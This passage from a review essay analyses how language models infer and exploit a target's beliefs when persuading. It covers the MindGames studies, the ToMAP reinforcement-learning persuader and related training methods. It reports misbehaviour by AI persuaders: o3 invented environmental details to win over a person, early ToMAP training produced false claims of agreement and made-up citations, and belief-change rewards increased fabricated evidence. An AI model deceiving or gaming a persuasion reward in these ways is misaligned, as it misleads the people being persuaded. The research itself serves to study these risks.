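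In the third experiment, targets acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. A persuader could now also succeed by changing what the target valued. The 79 participants played 422 games. The researchers discarded 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the first choice did not match the survey, which left 146, and o3 was the persuader in only 41 of these.

The table gives the results of all three experiments. The last two columns show the average number of questions asked and facts disclosed per game.

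| Target | Condition | People succeeded | o3 succeeded | People: questions / facts | o3: questions / facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% | 6.1 / 2.5 | 4.7 / 5.3 |
| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% | 3.4 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 4.0 |
| Person with assigned values | hidden | 34% | 51% | 1.6 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 4.4 |
| Person with assigned values | revealed | 35% | 66% | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.2 / 3.7 |
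| Person with own preferences | hidden | 37% | 43% | 1.3 / 2.6 | 0.6 / 5.1 |
| Person with own preferences | revealed | 54% | 94% | 1.3 / 1.8 | 1.1 / 4.9 |

When persuading people, o3 no longer trailed human persuaders in the hidden condition. Its lead was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.10 with assigned values and 0.58 with real preferences), so the safe conclusion is that it did about as well as they did. It got these results while asking roughly one question every two games.

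This is partly because people are more forthcoming than the program. They volunteer what they want to know or care about, so a persuader has less need to ask. But if o3 had used these hints to choose the right facts, those facts should also have persuaded the program. The researchers checked this by calculating what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its disclosures would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human persuaders persuaded 34% of people, and their disclosures would also have persuaded the program 2% of the time.

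Judged by their assigned values and the full facts, human targets in the second experiment chose better than the program would have in 19% of games and never chose worse, so those who changed their choice had not reasoned badly. In some games the persuader's proposal was better for both sides than the target's first choice. People who saw two equally good options could also give way to a persuader who cared more, whereas the program always kept its earlier choice in a tie.

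o3 also embellished. In a game about ocean energy, played with a target's real preferences, it explained that the turbine frames in its favoured proposal would serve as artificial reefs, and that 2% of project revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. The game tells persuaders only whether each attribute rises, falls or stays the same, so o3 had made these details up. The target asked several sceptical questions, received more invented detail, and chose o3's proposal.

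Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded partly by flooding people with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. When they accounted for both the number of different facts disclosed and message length, the number of facts had no detectable effect on success in either experiment with people, and longer messages were associated with less success in the second. However, the samples were small, and in much larger trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructing a model to supply facts made it more persuasive.

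### Why o3 did not find out what it needed

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without using planning theory of mind. They think human persuaders used causal theory of mind and so recognised when they needed to know more about the target, whereas o3 relied on associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them.

The experiments with people show fairly clearly that a persuader can succeed without choosing facts to fit the target's beliefs. They are much weaker evidence about whether o3 can choose facts this way, because human persuaders also asked fewer questions when they didn't need to. They asked the program 6.1 questions per game, but human targets only 1.6 or 1.3. The evidence that o3 lacks the ability comes from the first experiment, where asking was necessary and o3 still failed.

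The researchers acknowledge that o3 may instead be poor at planning over several steps, whether or not the plan involves someone's mind. The 2025 study offers some support for this. Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview on modified versions of the hidden condition, with 20 games of each. Hinting that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. It succeeded in 60% of games after seeing a complete example of a winning game, and in 80% when the format made it choose between asking and disclosing at every turn. Its normal success rate was between 10% and 20% (the paper gives inconsistent figures).

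An 80% success rate suggests that the model can reason about how beliefs and values lead to a choice. It used the answers well once it had asked the right questions, but it didn't usually ask before arguing until the format changed. Noticing what one doesn't know about another person is a large part of planning theory of mind, so the original failure is still a failure of that ability, though a narrower one than it first appeared. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also improved when it had to choose between asking and disclosing. It did not improve when the researchers described the target as an automated system and removed all mention of thinking and believing.

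Newer models have a similar weakness in problems that don't involve anyone's beliefs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine that lacked some necessary facts, which the models could request one at a time. The models generally recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, their guesses at the number missing were too low about four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking too early. Telling them the correct number helped only slightly. Yet models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, much as o3 did well once it could see the target's beliefs.

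A general weakness in gathering information therefore explains o3's failure better than a specific inability to think about minds, though both may contribute. The difference matters for forecasting because, if the problem is mainly habit, a developer might fix it with a different format or some extra training that lets the model use abilities it already has.

Another possible cause is that the program never volunteered relevant information, whereas people do in the conversations that models learn from. o3 may have depended on cues that a human target would have given. But many people who faced the same program with the same instructions adapted to it.

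GPT-4o's errors in classifying the messages probably made less difference. In a check of 74 messages, it agreed with a human rater 89% of the time on whether a message disclosed a fact and 95% of the time on whether it asked about the target's mental state. All eight disclosure errors were missed facts, so the program could sometimes fail to register an argument. However, the same classifier handled the revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of its games. Classification errors could have lowered that rate to 6% only if GPT-4o missed far more of o3's questions than the check suggests.

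Small samples are a serious problem only for the experiments with people. The 94% success rate with revealed preferences comes from 17 wins in the 18 games left after the researchers excluded 78% of the completed games in that group. When they put the excluded games back, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results was no longer significant. However, this analysis is also weak because the restored games can include targets who already preferred the persuader's proposal. The third experiment is therefore poor evidence that seeing a person's preferences made o3 more persuasive.

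### Reading beliefs from a conversation

Two benchmarks test whether models can infer beliefs from written dialogues, with no opportunity to ask anything.

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 525 persuasion dialogues from a collection written by a language model. In one, Bob invites Alice to tour a botanical garden when she would rather go shopping. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what each speaker wants, believes and intends at each turn, and which strategy the persuader will use next. The researchers compared eight models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable, with three graduate students.

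GPT-4o identified what the persuader wanted 99% of the time, which is easy because the persuader wants the same thing throughout. It identified what the target wanted only 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 69%, while students scored 85%. Models made many of their mistakes in the middle of a dialogue, when the target was hesitating and an accurate reading would probably help a persuader most.

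Yu and colleagues also counted the dialogues in which a model answered every question of a given kind correctly. GPT-4o did this for questions about the target's desires in 19% of dialogues and for questions about the target's beliefs in 36%, compared with 61% and 56% for the students. Yet GPT-4o correctly predicted the persuader's next strategy from four options 73% of the time. It could often name a suitable next move without having followed the target's changing state of mind, which resembles what o3 did with human targets.

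The dialogues are tidier than real arguments because the target always ends by agreeing or at least considering the proposal. A model could therefore do fairly well by assuming that resistance fades. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions test only an observer's understanding.

Multiple-choice tests may also make the models look better than they are. When Ma and colleagues had models state the target's beliefs in their own words, Gemini 3 Pro, without extra training, got only 18% right, although it identified the target's desire 72% of the time.

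*ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the PersuasiveToM dialogues to test whether inferring a target's mental state leads to a better argument. The model reads a dialogue and a short description of the audience, and writes down what each speaker believes, wants and intends. It then writes a persuasive reply, either with these notes in its prompt or without them. Some replies have to use facts and rebuttals, and others cues such as authority or popularity. This division comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory in which people may weigh the evidence carefully (the "central route") or rely on such cues (the "peripheral route").

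Another language model rated, from 0 to 2, how far each reply would change the target's attitude. The notes raised the average from 1.04 to 1.13 for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 0.41 to 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4. The three other models, all from the Llama and Qwen families, gained between 0.01 and 0.14. Gains were more consistent for replies that relied on cues than for those that relied on evidence, where ChatGPT-5.2's evidence was no better with the notes. Knowing the audience seems to have helped the models more with how to address people than with building a case.

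Wang and colleagues did not check these ratings against human judgements, so the ratings may be unreliable. Without the notes, the judge gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 1.09 for attitude change, more than twice the score of Claude Sonnet 4. That difference may reflect the judge's preferences more than how the replies would affect people.

### What later models do

The two MindGames papers cover o3, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. These models are now several generations old, and a current model might do much better in the hidden condition. GPT-5 succeeded in the tasks by Slater and colleagues, so at least one later model can plan how to produce a belief. But the characters in those tasks went wherever GPT-5 sent them and had no hidden values for it to discover. In that respect the tasks resemble the revealed condition, where o3 already did well.

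Later models do ask questions when their job is to help. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) had models recommend clothes, films and books to a simulated shopper after up to five turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. Models may learn to ask questions as part of being helpful, and may not do so when told to win an argument. A MindGames trial of GPT-5.2 could test this.

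Even in the shopping task, asking questions was not enough to find out what shoppers wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences, but after a conversation the shopper ended up with the right item only 28% of the time, and no model exceeded 56%. The simulated shoppers had no opinion about many features until the model showed them examples or explained the difference. When Saracay and colleagues asked 25 real people about ten features of a sweater, all of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature.

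The targets in MindGames can always answer when the persuader asks what they value, but a real person may have no belief to report. For example, someone may never have compared the prices of lentils and beef. A persuader who explains the prices in order to ask about them has already begun to influence what that person thinks.

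## ToMAP: predicting objections, estimating agreement and training on attitude change

A persuader needs to ask fewer questions if it can predict a target's objections and judge from the conversation how strongly the target holds each one. Han and colleagues built ToMAP ("Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader") on this idea. They released it in May 2025 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The persuader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. ToMAP adds predictions about the target to the model's prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward arguments that raise the target's agreement.

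The target is another language model. In a standard conversation each side takes three turns, and each turn contains a private plan and an argument of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). The persuader is instructed to keep arguing for its claim whatever it hears. The target is told to start out opposed, but to be "sensible" and consider the quality of the arguments.

### Three predicted objections

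Before the conversation, the persuader model receives the opposite of its claim and lists ten reasons to believe it, strongest first. ToMAP uses three of these as counterclaims. In the paper's example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president, pointing to its costs. Its prompt contains three counterclaims and an estimate of how far the target agrees with each:

| Counterclaim | Estimated agreement |
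|---|---|
| The vice president takes over if the president dies, resigns or becomes unable to serve | 7/8 |
| The vice president presides over the Senate and can break a tied vote | 4/8 |
| The vice president supports the president's work and represents the country in diplomatic or ceremonial roles | 8/8 |

The persuader must not accept these claims, and it may refute them when necessary. Its instructions don't specify which claim to address, so it has to learn through training which choice works. It could ignore the succession, because the target is nearly certain about it, and argue about the Senate, where the target is undecided. Or it could treat the succession as the real obstacle and propose another way to replace a president.

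The estimates measure how strongly the target agrees with each counterclaim, but not how much that counterclaim affects its opinion of the office. A target may agree completely that vice presidents attend ceremonies but think this is a poor reason to have a vice president. The persuader might still learn from the reward which kinds of objection usually matter.

Han and colleagues generated the counterclaims in advance, once per topic, because training did not appear to change them. A persuader discussing the vice presidency therefore gets the same three objections at every turn, whichever target it faces, and only the estimates vary. If the target raises a fourth objection, the persuader can read and answer it in the conversation, but it gets no estimate of how strongly the target holds it.

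To check whether the predicted objections were realistic, Han and colleagues had the persuader and three target models each write three reasons supporting the same claims. They then matched up the reasons and found an average similarity in meaning of about 74%. On anti-discrimination laws, for instance, both the persuader and one target wrote that such laws deter discrimination. The 74% is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two quite different arguments on one topic would be. It also comes from comparing language models with one another, and since they learn from much the same text, it is weak evidence of what objections people would raise.

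### Estimating agreement without asking

Prompting a language model to estimate the target's agreement gave poor results, so Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier. A text encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes the conversation and the counterclaim separately. A small neural network takes both lists and outputs one of five ratings, from "disagree" to "agree".

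To train the classifier, Han and colleagues took conversations from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, in which the persuader had no predictions about its target, and asked the target to rate the claims at each stage. They balanced the data so that all five ratings were equally common, which left about 25,300 training examples. Once trained, the classifier needs only the conversation, not the target's ratings.

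| Method | Exactly right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 22% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40% | 2.3 |
| ToMAP's classifier | 60% | 1.6 |

The classifier did much better than GPT-4o, although it had the advantage of training on this target's answers. It was still wrong two times in five, and many of those errors were large. With the answers numbered from 0 to 4, its mean squared error was 1.6 over all cases, or about 4 per wrong answer. Missing by two steps each time, such as predicting "partly disagree" when the target answered "partly agree", would give the same figure.

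The training and test conversations all used the same target model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another model might express doubt differently, so the classifier could be less accurate with it.

### From ratings to a reward

After each of its turns, the target rates the persuader's claim from 0 ("disagree") to 4 ("agree"). Language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so the target rates the opposite too. If a is the rating of the claim and b the rating of its opposite, the agreement score is

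S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8.

Suppose the target partly disagrees that the United States should abolish the vice presidency (a = 1) and partly agrees that it should keep it (b = 3). The score is 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25. If an argument about costs makes the target neutral about abolition (a = 2) and the other rating doesn't change, the score rises to 0.375. A target that agrees with everything scores 0.5, so a persuader can't raise the score above 0.5 just by making the target agreeable. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the target is neutral about both statements or that it agrees with both.

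The reward divides a gain by the room left above the previous score:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before).

When the score falls, the program divides the loss by the previous score instead. The same change of one-eighth can therefore have very different rewards:

| Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 / 0.75 = 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.50 |
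| 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 / 0.25 = −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.125 / 0.75 = −0.17 |

Han and colleagues reason that agreement is harder to raise when it is already high. But the formula also discourages risky arguments when the target disagrees. At an agreement of 0.25, which is about where the training target starts on average, a step backwards lowers the reward three times as much as a step forwards raises it. An argument equally likely to produce either step would have an expected reward of −0.17 at 0.25 and +0.17 at 0.75. The reward should therefore push the persuader towards safe arguments early on and bolder ones once the target mostly agrees.

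In ToMAP, Han and colleagues score each argument only by the target's next rating, because they found it difficult to train the persuader on whole conversations. This gives the persuader little reason to ask questions. If it asks for the target's main objection, the answer may lead to a better argument two turns later, but the question itself receives almost no reward.

The reward also includes smaller terms for presentation. The persuader receives up to 0.2 for using the required format and loses a little for arguments that are too long or repeat earlier ones. The penalty for repetition is very weak. A word-for-word copy of an earlier argument would reduce the reward by 0.09, so if it moved a target from 0.25 to 0.375, the persuader would still gain more than it lost.

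Han and colleagues trained the persuader on 18,200 claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Training took 200 steps on five workstation graphics cards, and the small amount of computing needed is a safety concern in itself.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward doesn't check whether an argument is true. In early experiments the persuader exploited this by announcing that the target had agreed when it hadn't, citing scientific papers that didn't exist, and giving broad outlines without explaining them. Han and colleagues reduced these tricks by adjusting the reward and telling the persuader in its prompt not to use unverified information, but they describe the fixes as heuristic rather than fundamental safeguards.

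Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured how far this can go. They used historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to spot. One model played the prosecutor and another the juror. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's probability of conviction, plus a small term for correct format.

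When the juror started at a probability of 0.1, a prosecutor based on Qwen3-4B raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Training also made the model fabricate more on other tasks, such as persuading someone to view a house. False claims were among the tactics most strongly associated with large changes in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, and a reward based only on belief change doesn't distinguish between the two.

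These prosecutors had no module for modelling the juror, so the reward alone was enough to produce fabrication. ToMAP's reward is similar, and its targets all start out opposed, as they did where Wei and colleagues saw the most fabrication. But ToMAP also had instructions and reward terms meant to discourage such tricks, so fabrication may not increase as much. Counting invented claims before and after training would show how much ToMAP's success depends on them.

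### Results against three targets

Han and colleagues tested ToMAP on new claims from ChangeMyView, on claims from a persuasion dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and on topics from args.me, a collection of arguments from debate websites. According to their code's documentation, the reported results use only 20% of the ChangeMyView test claims and half of those from args.me. The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, which the persuader had trained against, and two models not used in its training, LLaMa 3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4.

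The table shows the average shift in agreement after each side has taken three turns. A shift of 100 would be a move from complete disagreement to complete agreement. "Plain reinforcement learning" uses the same small model and training as ToMAP, but without counterclaims or estimates. The other three persuaders are larger models that received instructions but no extra training.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMa 3.1-8B | Phi-4 | Average |
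|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 17.0 |

In their abstract, Han and colleagues highlight a relative gain of 39.4% over GPT-4o, a difference of five points out of 100 (17.5 against 12.5). This is impressive for a model with three billion parameters, but GPT-4o was one of the weaker large models in the test. ToMAP leads Gemma-3-27B by 0.2 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.5, which Han and colleagues call marginal.

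Even these small leads depend on including Qwen2.5-7B, the target ToMAP trained against. Against LLaMa 3.1 and Phi-4 alone, ToMAP averages about 17 points, while Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 average about 20. GPT-4o also does better than ToMAP against Phi-4. ToMAP had thousands of practice conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and the large models had none, so some of its overall lead probably comes from familiarity with that target.

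The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is fairer, because both persuaders practised on the same target. ToMAP does better by 4.5 points against Qwen2.5 and by 5.8 against Phi-4, but against LLaMa 3.1 it does worse on all three sets of claims, by an average of 1.6 points. The lead against Phi-4 is mostly due to plain reinforcement learning making the persuader worse. The untrained model already scored 21.5 against Phi-4, and ToMAP added little to that.

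Most targets did not end up agreeing with the persuader. Qwen2.5 started at about 30 out of 100, so a shift of 19 points left it roughly neutral on average. LLaMa 3.1 started at about 21 and finished at about 32.

The figures for plain reinforcement learning changed between the two versions of the paper. In May 2025, its average shifts were 12.0 against Qwen2.5, 16.5 against LLaMa 3.1 and 12.9 against Phi-4. The later figures differ by about three points each, while ToMAP's changed by less than one. The text of the 2026 version still reports a 17.78% gain from reinforcement learning and a further 26.14% from the predictions. These percentages roughly fit the older results, but the revised averages imply gains of about 24% and 20%.

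Han and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between ToMAP and plain reinforcement learning (p < 0.01), based on three rounds of conversations. Those rounds measure random variation between conversations, but not how much the results would vary if someone retrained both persuaders from scratch. The revision suggests that this variation from retraining could be as large as some of the differences in the table.

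### How much the estimates contribute

ToMAP adds both information and training, so Han and colleagues removed or altered parts of it to see what each contributed. Giving the counterclaims and estimates to the untrained model improved its results very little, and on some tests made them worse. When they took this information away from the trained persuader, its results usually fell, so the small model evidently had to learn how to use the predictions.

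Other variants, all tested against Qwen2.5-7B, concern the quality of the estimates. ToMAP is the same trained model in the last four rows, and only the numbers beside the counterclaims differ:

| Persuader | Average agreement shift |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 8.4 |
| Trained with counterclaims but no estimates | 11.9 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 |
| ToMAP with random estimates | 17.8 |
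| ToMAP told that the target fully agrees with every counterclaim | 18.1 |
| ToMAP with the target's true answers | 19.1 |
| ToMAP with the classifier's estimates | 19.2 |

The persuader trained with counterclaims but no agreement estimates did worse than the one trained with no information about the target, although the two were almost level in the May 2025 figures. It may have spent turns on objections that the target didn't hold. Han and colleagues conclude from this result, and from the lower scores with false estimates, that the classifier is crucial.

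ToMAP beats plain reinforcement learning by 4.5 points, and still beats it by 3.1 when random numbers replace its estimates of the target's agreement. If the persuader depended on knowing which objections the target held, the drop should have been much larger. Training with the estimates seems to have made it better at persuading this target in general, and accurate estimates during the conversation added only another 1.4 points.

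Another possible explanation is that the persuader forms its own impression of the target from the conversation, which is also the classifier's only input, and disregards an estimate that contradicts what the target has just said. The persuader would then be modelling the target to some extent, but the classifier's estimates would be largely redundant.

The true answers are a better test of whether more knowledge helps, because they come from questioning the target directly and can reveal things it never mentioned. The average shift was 19.1 with the true answers and 19.2 with the estimates. The true answers did slightly better on two sets of claims and worse on the third. The classifier is wrong 40% of the time, so the similar averages more likely mean that the persuader gained little from precise knowledge of what the target believed. Han and colleagues instead treat the result as evidence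 that the classifier is good enough. A persuader trained with the true answers might make better use of them.

### Longer conversations and different arguments

ToMAP's advantage over plain reinforcement learning grew when Han and colleagues extended the conversations from three turns each to ten. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, the plain persuader's agreement shift stopped growing after the first few turns and then fell somewhat. ToMAP's kept growing, and by the tenth turn it was 10.6 points larger than the plain persuader's and 11.9 points larger than the untrained model's.

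Repetition probably accounts for part of this. Late in training, up to 12% of the plain persuader's wording overlapped with its previous turn, and the penalty for that was only 0.002. The versions with counterclaims repeated themselves less, since they had three other subjects to discuss. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the persuader with counterclaims and no estimates also avoided repetition, yet was no more persuasive than the plain one in three-turn conversations.

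ToMAP's private plans also grew longer during training, while its arguments stayed about the same length. Han and colleagues interpret the longer plans as a sign that ToMAP was reasoning in more detail about its target. Plan length is weak evidence of that, because a persuader with more information in its prompt has more to write about, whether or not it uses the information well.

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o label nine techniques in the arguments of ToMAP and the untrained model. ToMAP more often began from common ground, answered objections before the target raised them, and won agreement on a mild point before moving to a stronger one. It also used evidence slightly more often. It used less rhetoric and made fewer appeals to authority and to what other people do.

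In one example, ToMAP generates an argument that putting productivity above everything else harms well-being and creativity. The argument starts with a concession that the target's points are valid and a suggestion that modern workplaces value productivity because it is profitable. It then lists stress, burnout and lost creativity, and ends with the conclusion that productivity needs to be balanced with other things. The argument is conciliatory and takes some account of why the target might disagree.

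The comparison leaves out plain reinforcement learning, so the change in style might come mainly from training in general rather than from the predictions. The labels also record only the kind of appeal, not its quality. In the productivity example, the sentence labelled as evidence lists some bad effects but cites no facts or studies. A fabricated study would also count as an appeal to evidence, which matters because the persuader learned to invent papers in early experiments.

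### Other targets and newer persuaders

The 2026 version of the paper adds two more targets that ToMAP had not trained against. With Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model, ToMAP's average shift was 12.1, compared with 7.7 for plain reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o-mini, the two methods did about the same, at 10.8 and 10.9. Across all five targets, the predictions clearly helped with three, made no difference with one and did some harm with one.

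Two of the three successes were with Qwen models, which are from the same family as the persuader and the classifier's training target. Models in one family may express agreement and doubt in similar ways, which would make the estimates more accurate for them. But Phi-4 doesn't fit this explanation, and five targets are too few to establish a pattern.

Han and colleagues describe one topic on which ToMAP's results differed widely across three target models. ToMAP argued that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen2.5's agreement rose by 0.375, and it ended by conceding that an abrupt increase could have unwanted effects. Phi-4's agreement didn't change, and LLaMa 3.1's fell by 0.25.

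ToMAP made much the same case to all three, citing different combinations of thin profit margins, inflation and layoffs. LLaMa 3.1 replied that research, including work from the Federal Reserve, often finds no fall in employment after a rise in the minimum wage. In the shortened transcript, ToMAP's next argument returns to inflation and market pressures and doesn't mention the research. An opponent model is supposed to help a persuader answer such objections, and even a persuader without one could have answered this one after reading the reply.

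Every target in these experiments was a program, although Han and colleagues also compared one set of a program's judgements with those of human readers. Of the large persuaders, GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 from early 2025, so ToMAP's results can't show how a small trained persuader would compare with the leading models of late 2026.

A newer experiment makes it plausible that training still gives small models an advantage. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter persuader in conversations about subjects such as healthcare and personal finance. They rewarded it for the target's final decision, for a judge's rating of its strategy, and for changes in the target's answers to three hidden questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The target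 fully accepted the trained persuader's proposal in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained persuader, Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better than Haiku. Both are newer than the models ToMAP was compared with, though neither was among the strongest models by then.

Their method also gives each message credit for changes in belief later in the conversation, whereas ToMAP's reward only counts changes up to the next reply. About 80% of the trained persuader's opening messages contained a question about the target's concerns. The reward may not be the only reason for these questions, because Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to ask questions before arguing, without this training.

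Liu and colleagues found that a persuader rewarded only for changes in belief, and not for the final decision, obtained many conditional acceptances but full acceptance in only 19.2% of conversations. This suggests that a persuader with a reward like ToMAP's could learn to make a target more receptive without getting it to commit.

Success again depended on the target. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on 60 scenarios with different models as the target. It won full acceptance in 52% of conversations with Qwen3-14B, the model it had trained against, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike ToMAP, their persuader did better with every target than the untrained persuaders they compared it with.

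## Other methods of training persuaders to infer mental states

ToMAP learns from changes in its target's stated agreement. Researchers have also trained persuaders on simulated continuations of a conversation, on labels and grades, and in settings that provide a record of what the other party knows or is like. A persuader must estimate someone's knowledge correctly to score well against such a record, whereas it can win them over while misreading them.

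### Learning from how the conversation turns out

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a dialogue agent called ToMAgent by looking ahead in the dialogue. The scenarios come from Sotopia, a collection of role-plays in which each speaker has a private goal. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one friend wants to keep and the other wants to share.

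For each unfinished conversation, the model writes two descriptions of the mental states involved and two possible replies for each description. A description must cover at least three of five things: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge. A program then continues the conversation from each reply for up to four turns, with another language model as the partner, and a judge model scores from 0 to 10 how far each speaker got what they wanted. If the two speakers' scores average 9 or more, the description and its reply become training examples. If no pair reaches 9, the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the chosen description from the conversation, and the chosen reply from the conversation and the description.

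The table shows average goal scores over 90 scenarios, with a copy of the same model playing each speaker:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.25 | 7.26 | 6.11 |
| Untrained, but writes down mental states first | 5.93 | 7.30 | 6.67 |
| Trained on the chosen replies only | 6.60 | 7.43 | 6.88 |
| Trained on the chosen mental states only | 6.69 | 7.46 | 6.46 |
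| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 6.84 | 7.67 | 7.48 |

The full method did best with all three models, but training on the replies alone accounts for much of the gain. Adding the mental-state descriptions raised scores by another 0.24 points for each Qwen model and 0.60 for Llama. Scores varied by about 0.13 between repeated runs, so the Qwen differences are modest. However, the model was given a mental-state description when it originally wrote the replies, so the comparison may understate what the descriptions contribute.

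A persuader usually faces someone who hasn't had its training. Hwang and colleagues tested ToMAgent in this situation by pairing it with untrained partners of four sizes on the 14 hardest scenarios. Averaged over the four, the 7B version scored 4.29 on its own goal, compared with 4.02 for the untrained model that wrote down mental states first. The 3B version scored 3.77, slightly below the untrained model's 3.85, while its partners did better in every pairing. This is a natural result of choosing training examples by the average of both speakers' scores. That rule suits a scenario where two campers have one blanket between them, but it may teach a persuader to concede. Only 13 of the 90 scenarios were about persuasion.

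In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You rewarded only the persuader's success. They took claims from debate collections and built a training environment based on the theory of Bayesian persuasion. The persuader's prompt contains the claim, the target's starting belief and the target's possible stances. The persuader writes a message, and a target model that doesn't change during training picks one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward is how far the target's stance rises on that scale.

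Training a Llama model with three billion parameters on about 2,700 examples raised its average gain over three rounds from 0.21 points to 0.38. With a single message, the gain stayed near zero, rising from −0.01 to 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, gained 1.27 over three rounds. Some of the improvement carried over to targets that the small persuader hadn't trained against. Its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen model. The choice of target made a bigger difference than the training, since the untrained persuader moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained one moved a Llama target.

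The environment departs from the theory, as ordinary conversation does, because the target isn't told how the persuader chose its evidence. The target also may not update its beliefs rationally. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested language models on decisions about whether to convict. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct Bayesian answers, but every model deviated from Bayesian updating, even when prompted to follow it.

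Cheng and You's persuader doesn't have to write down an opponent model or infer the target's starting belief, which the prompt supplies. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, likewise taught persuaders to choose among eleven tactics by training them only on which tactics had succeeded or failed.

The hidden questions that Liu and colleagues use in training measure the target's state directly, although their persuader doesn't have to write down an opponent model either. After each reply, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the target a yes-or-no question, such as whether the persuader has understood its real worry. It reads off the probabilities that the target model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and subtracts one from the other. The average over three questions is the belief score B,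 and the reward for turn t is

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

If B rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.3. The program then deletes the copy, so the persuader never sees the questions. Adding this reward raised full acceptance to 52.5%, from 35.8% for the best persuader rewarded only for outcomes. Calculating the reward requires access to the target's internal probabilities, so this method can't be used to train a persuader against people.

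### Learning from labels and grades

The belief-desire-intention method of Ma and colleagues relies on labelled examples, which they created by annotating the 525 dialogues from PersuasiveToM. They kept 504 of these in a dataset called ToM-BPD. A language model proposed the labels and volunteers corrected them. Of the 23 volunteers who took a qualification test, 15 passed.

These labels don't change the model's weights. Instead, 1,564 labelled turns from 404 of the dialogues serve as a library of past cases that a program consults at each step:

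1. For desire, the language model summarises the current turn, and the program finds the five cases with the most similar summaries. If four of them have the label "unwilling", the library gives "unwilling" a probability of 0.8. The program averages this with the language model's own estimate. If that was 0.3, the result is 0.55.
2. For belief, the program puts similar cases with the same desire into the prompt, and the model writes a sentence about what the target believes.
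3. For strategy, the program finds ten cases that resemble both the summary and the belief. It combines the strategies used in them with the model's own preference, and gives the library 70% of the weight.

The library raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 100 dialogues held back for testing from 50% to 73% for desire, from 39% to 55% for belief and from 21% to 40% for strategy. Without the library, GPT-5 scored 72%, 22% and 23%, respectively.

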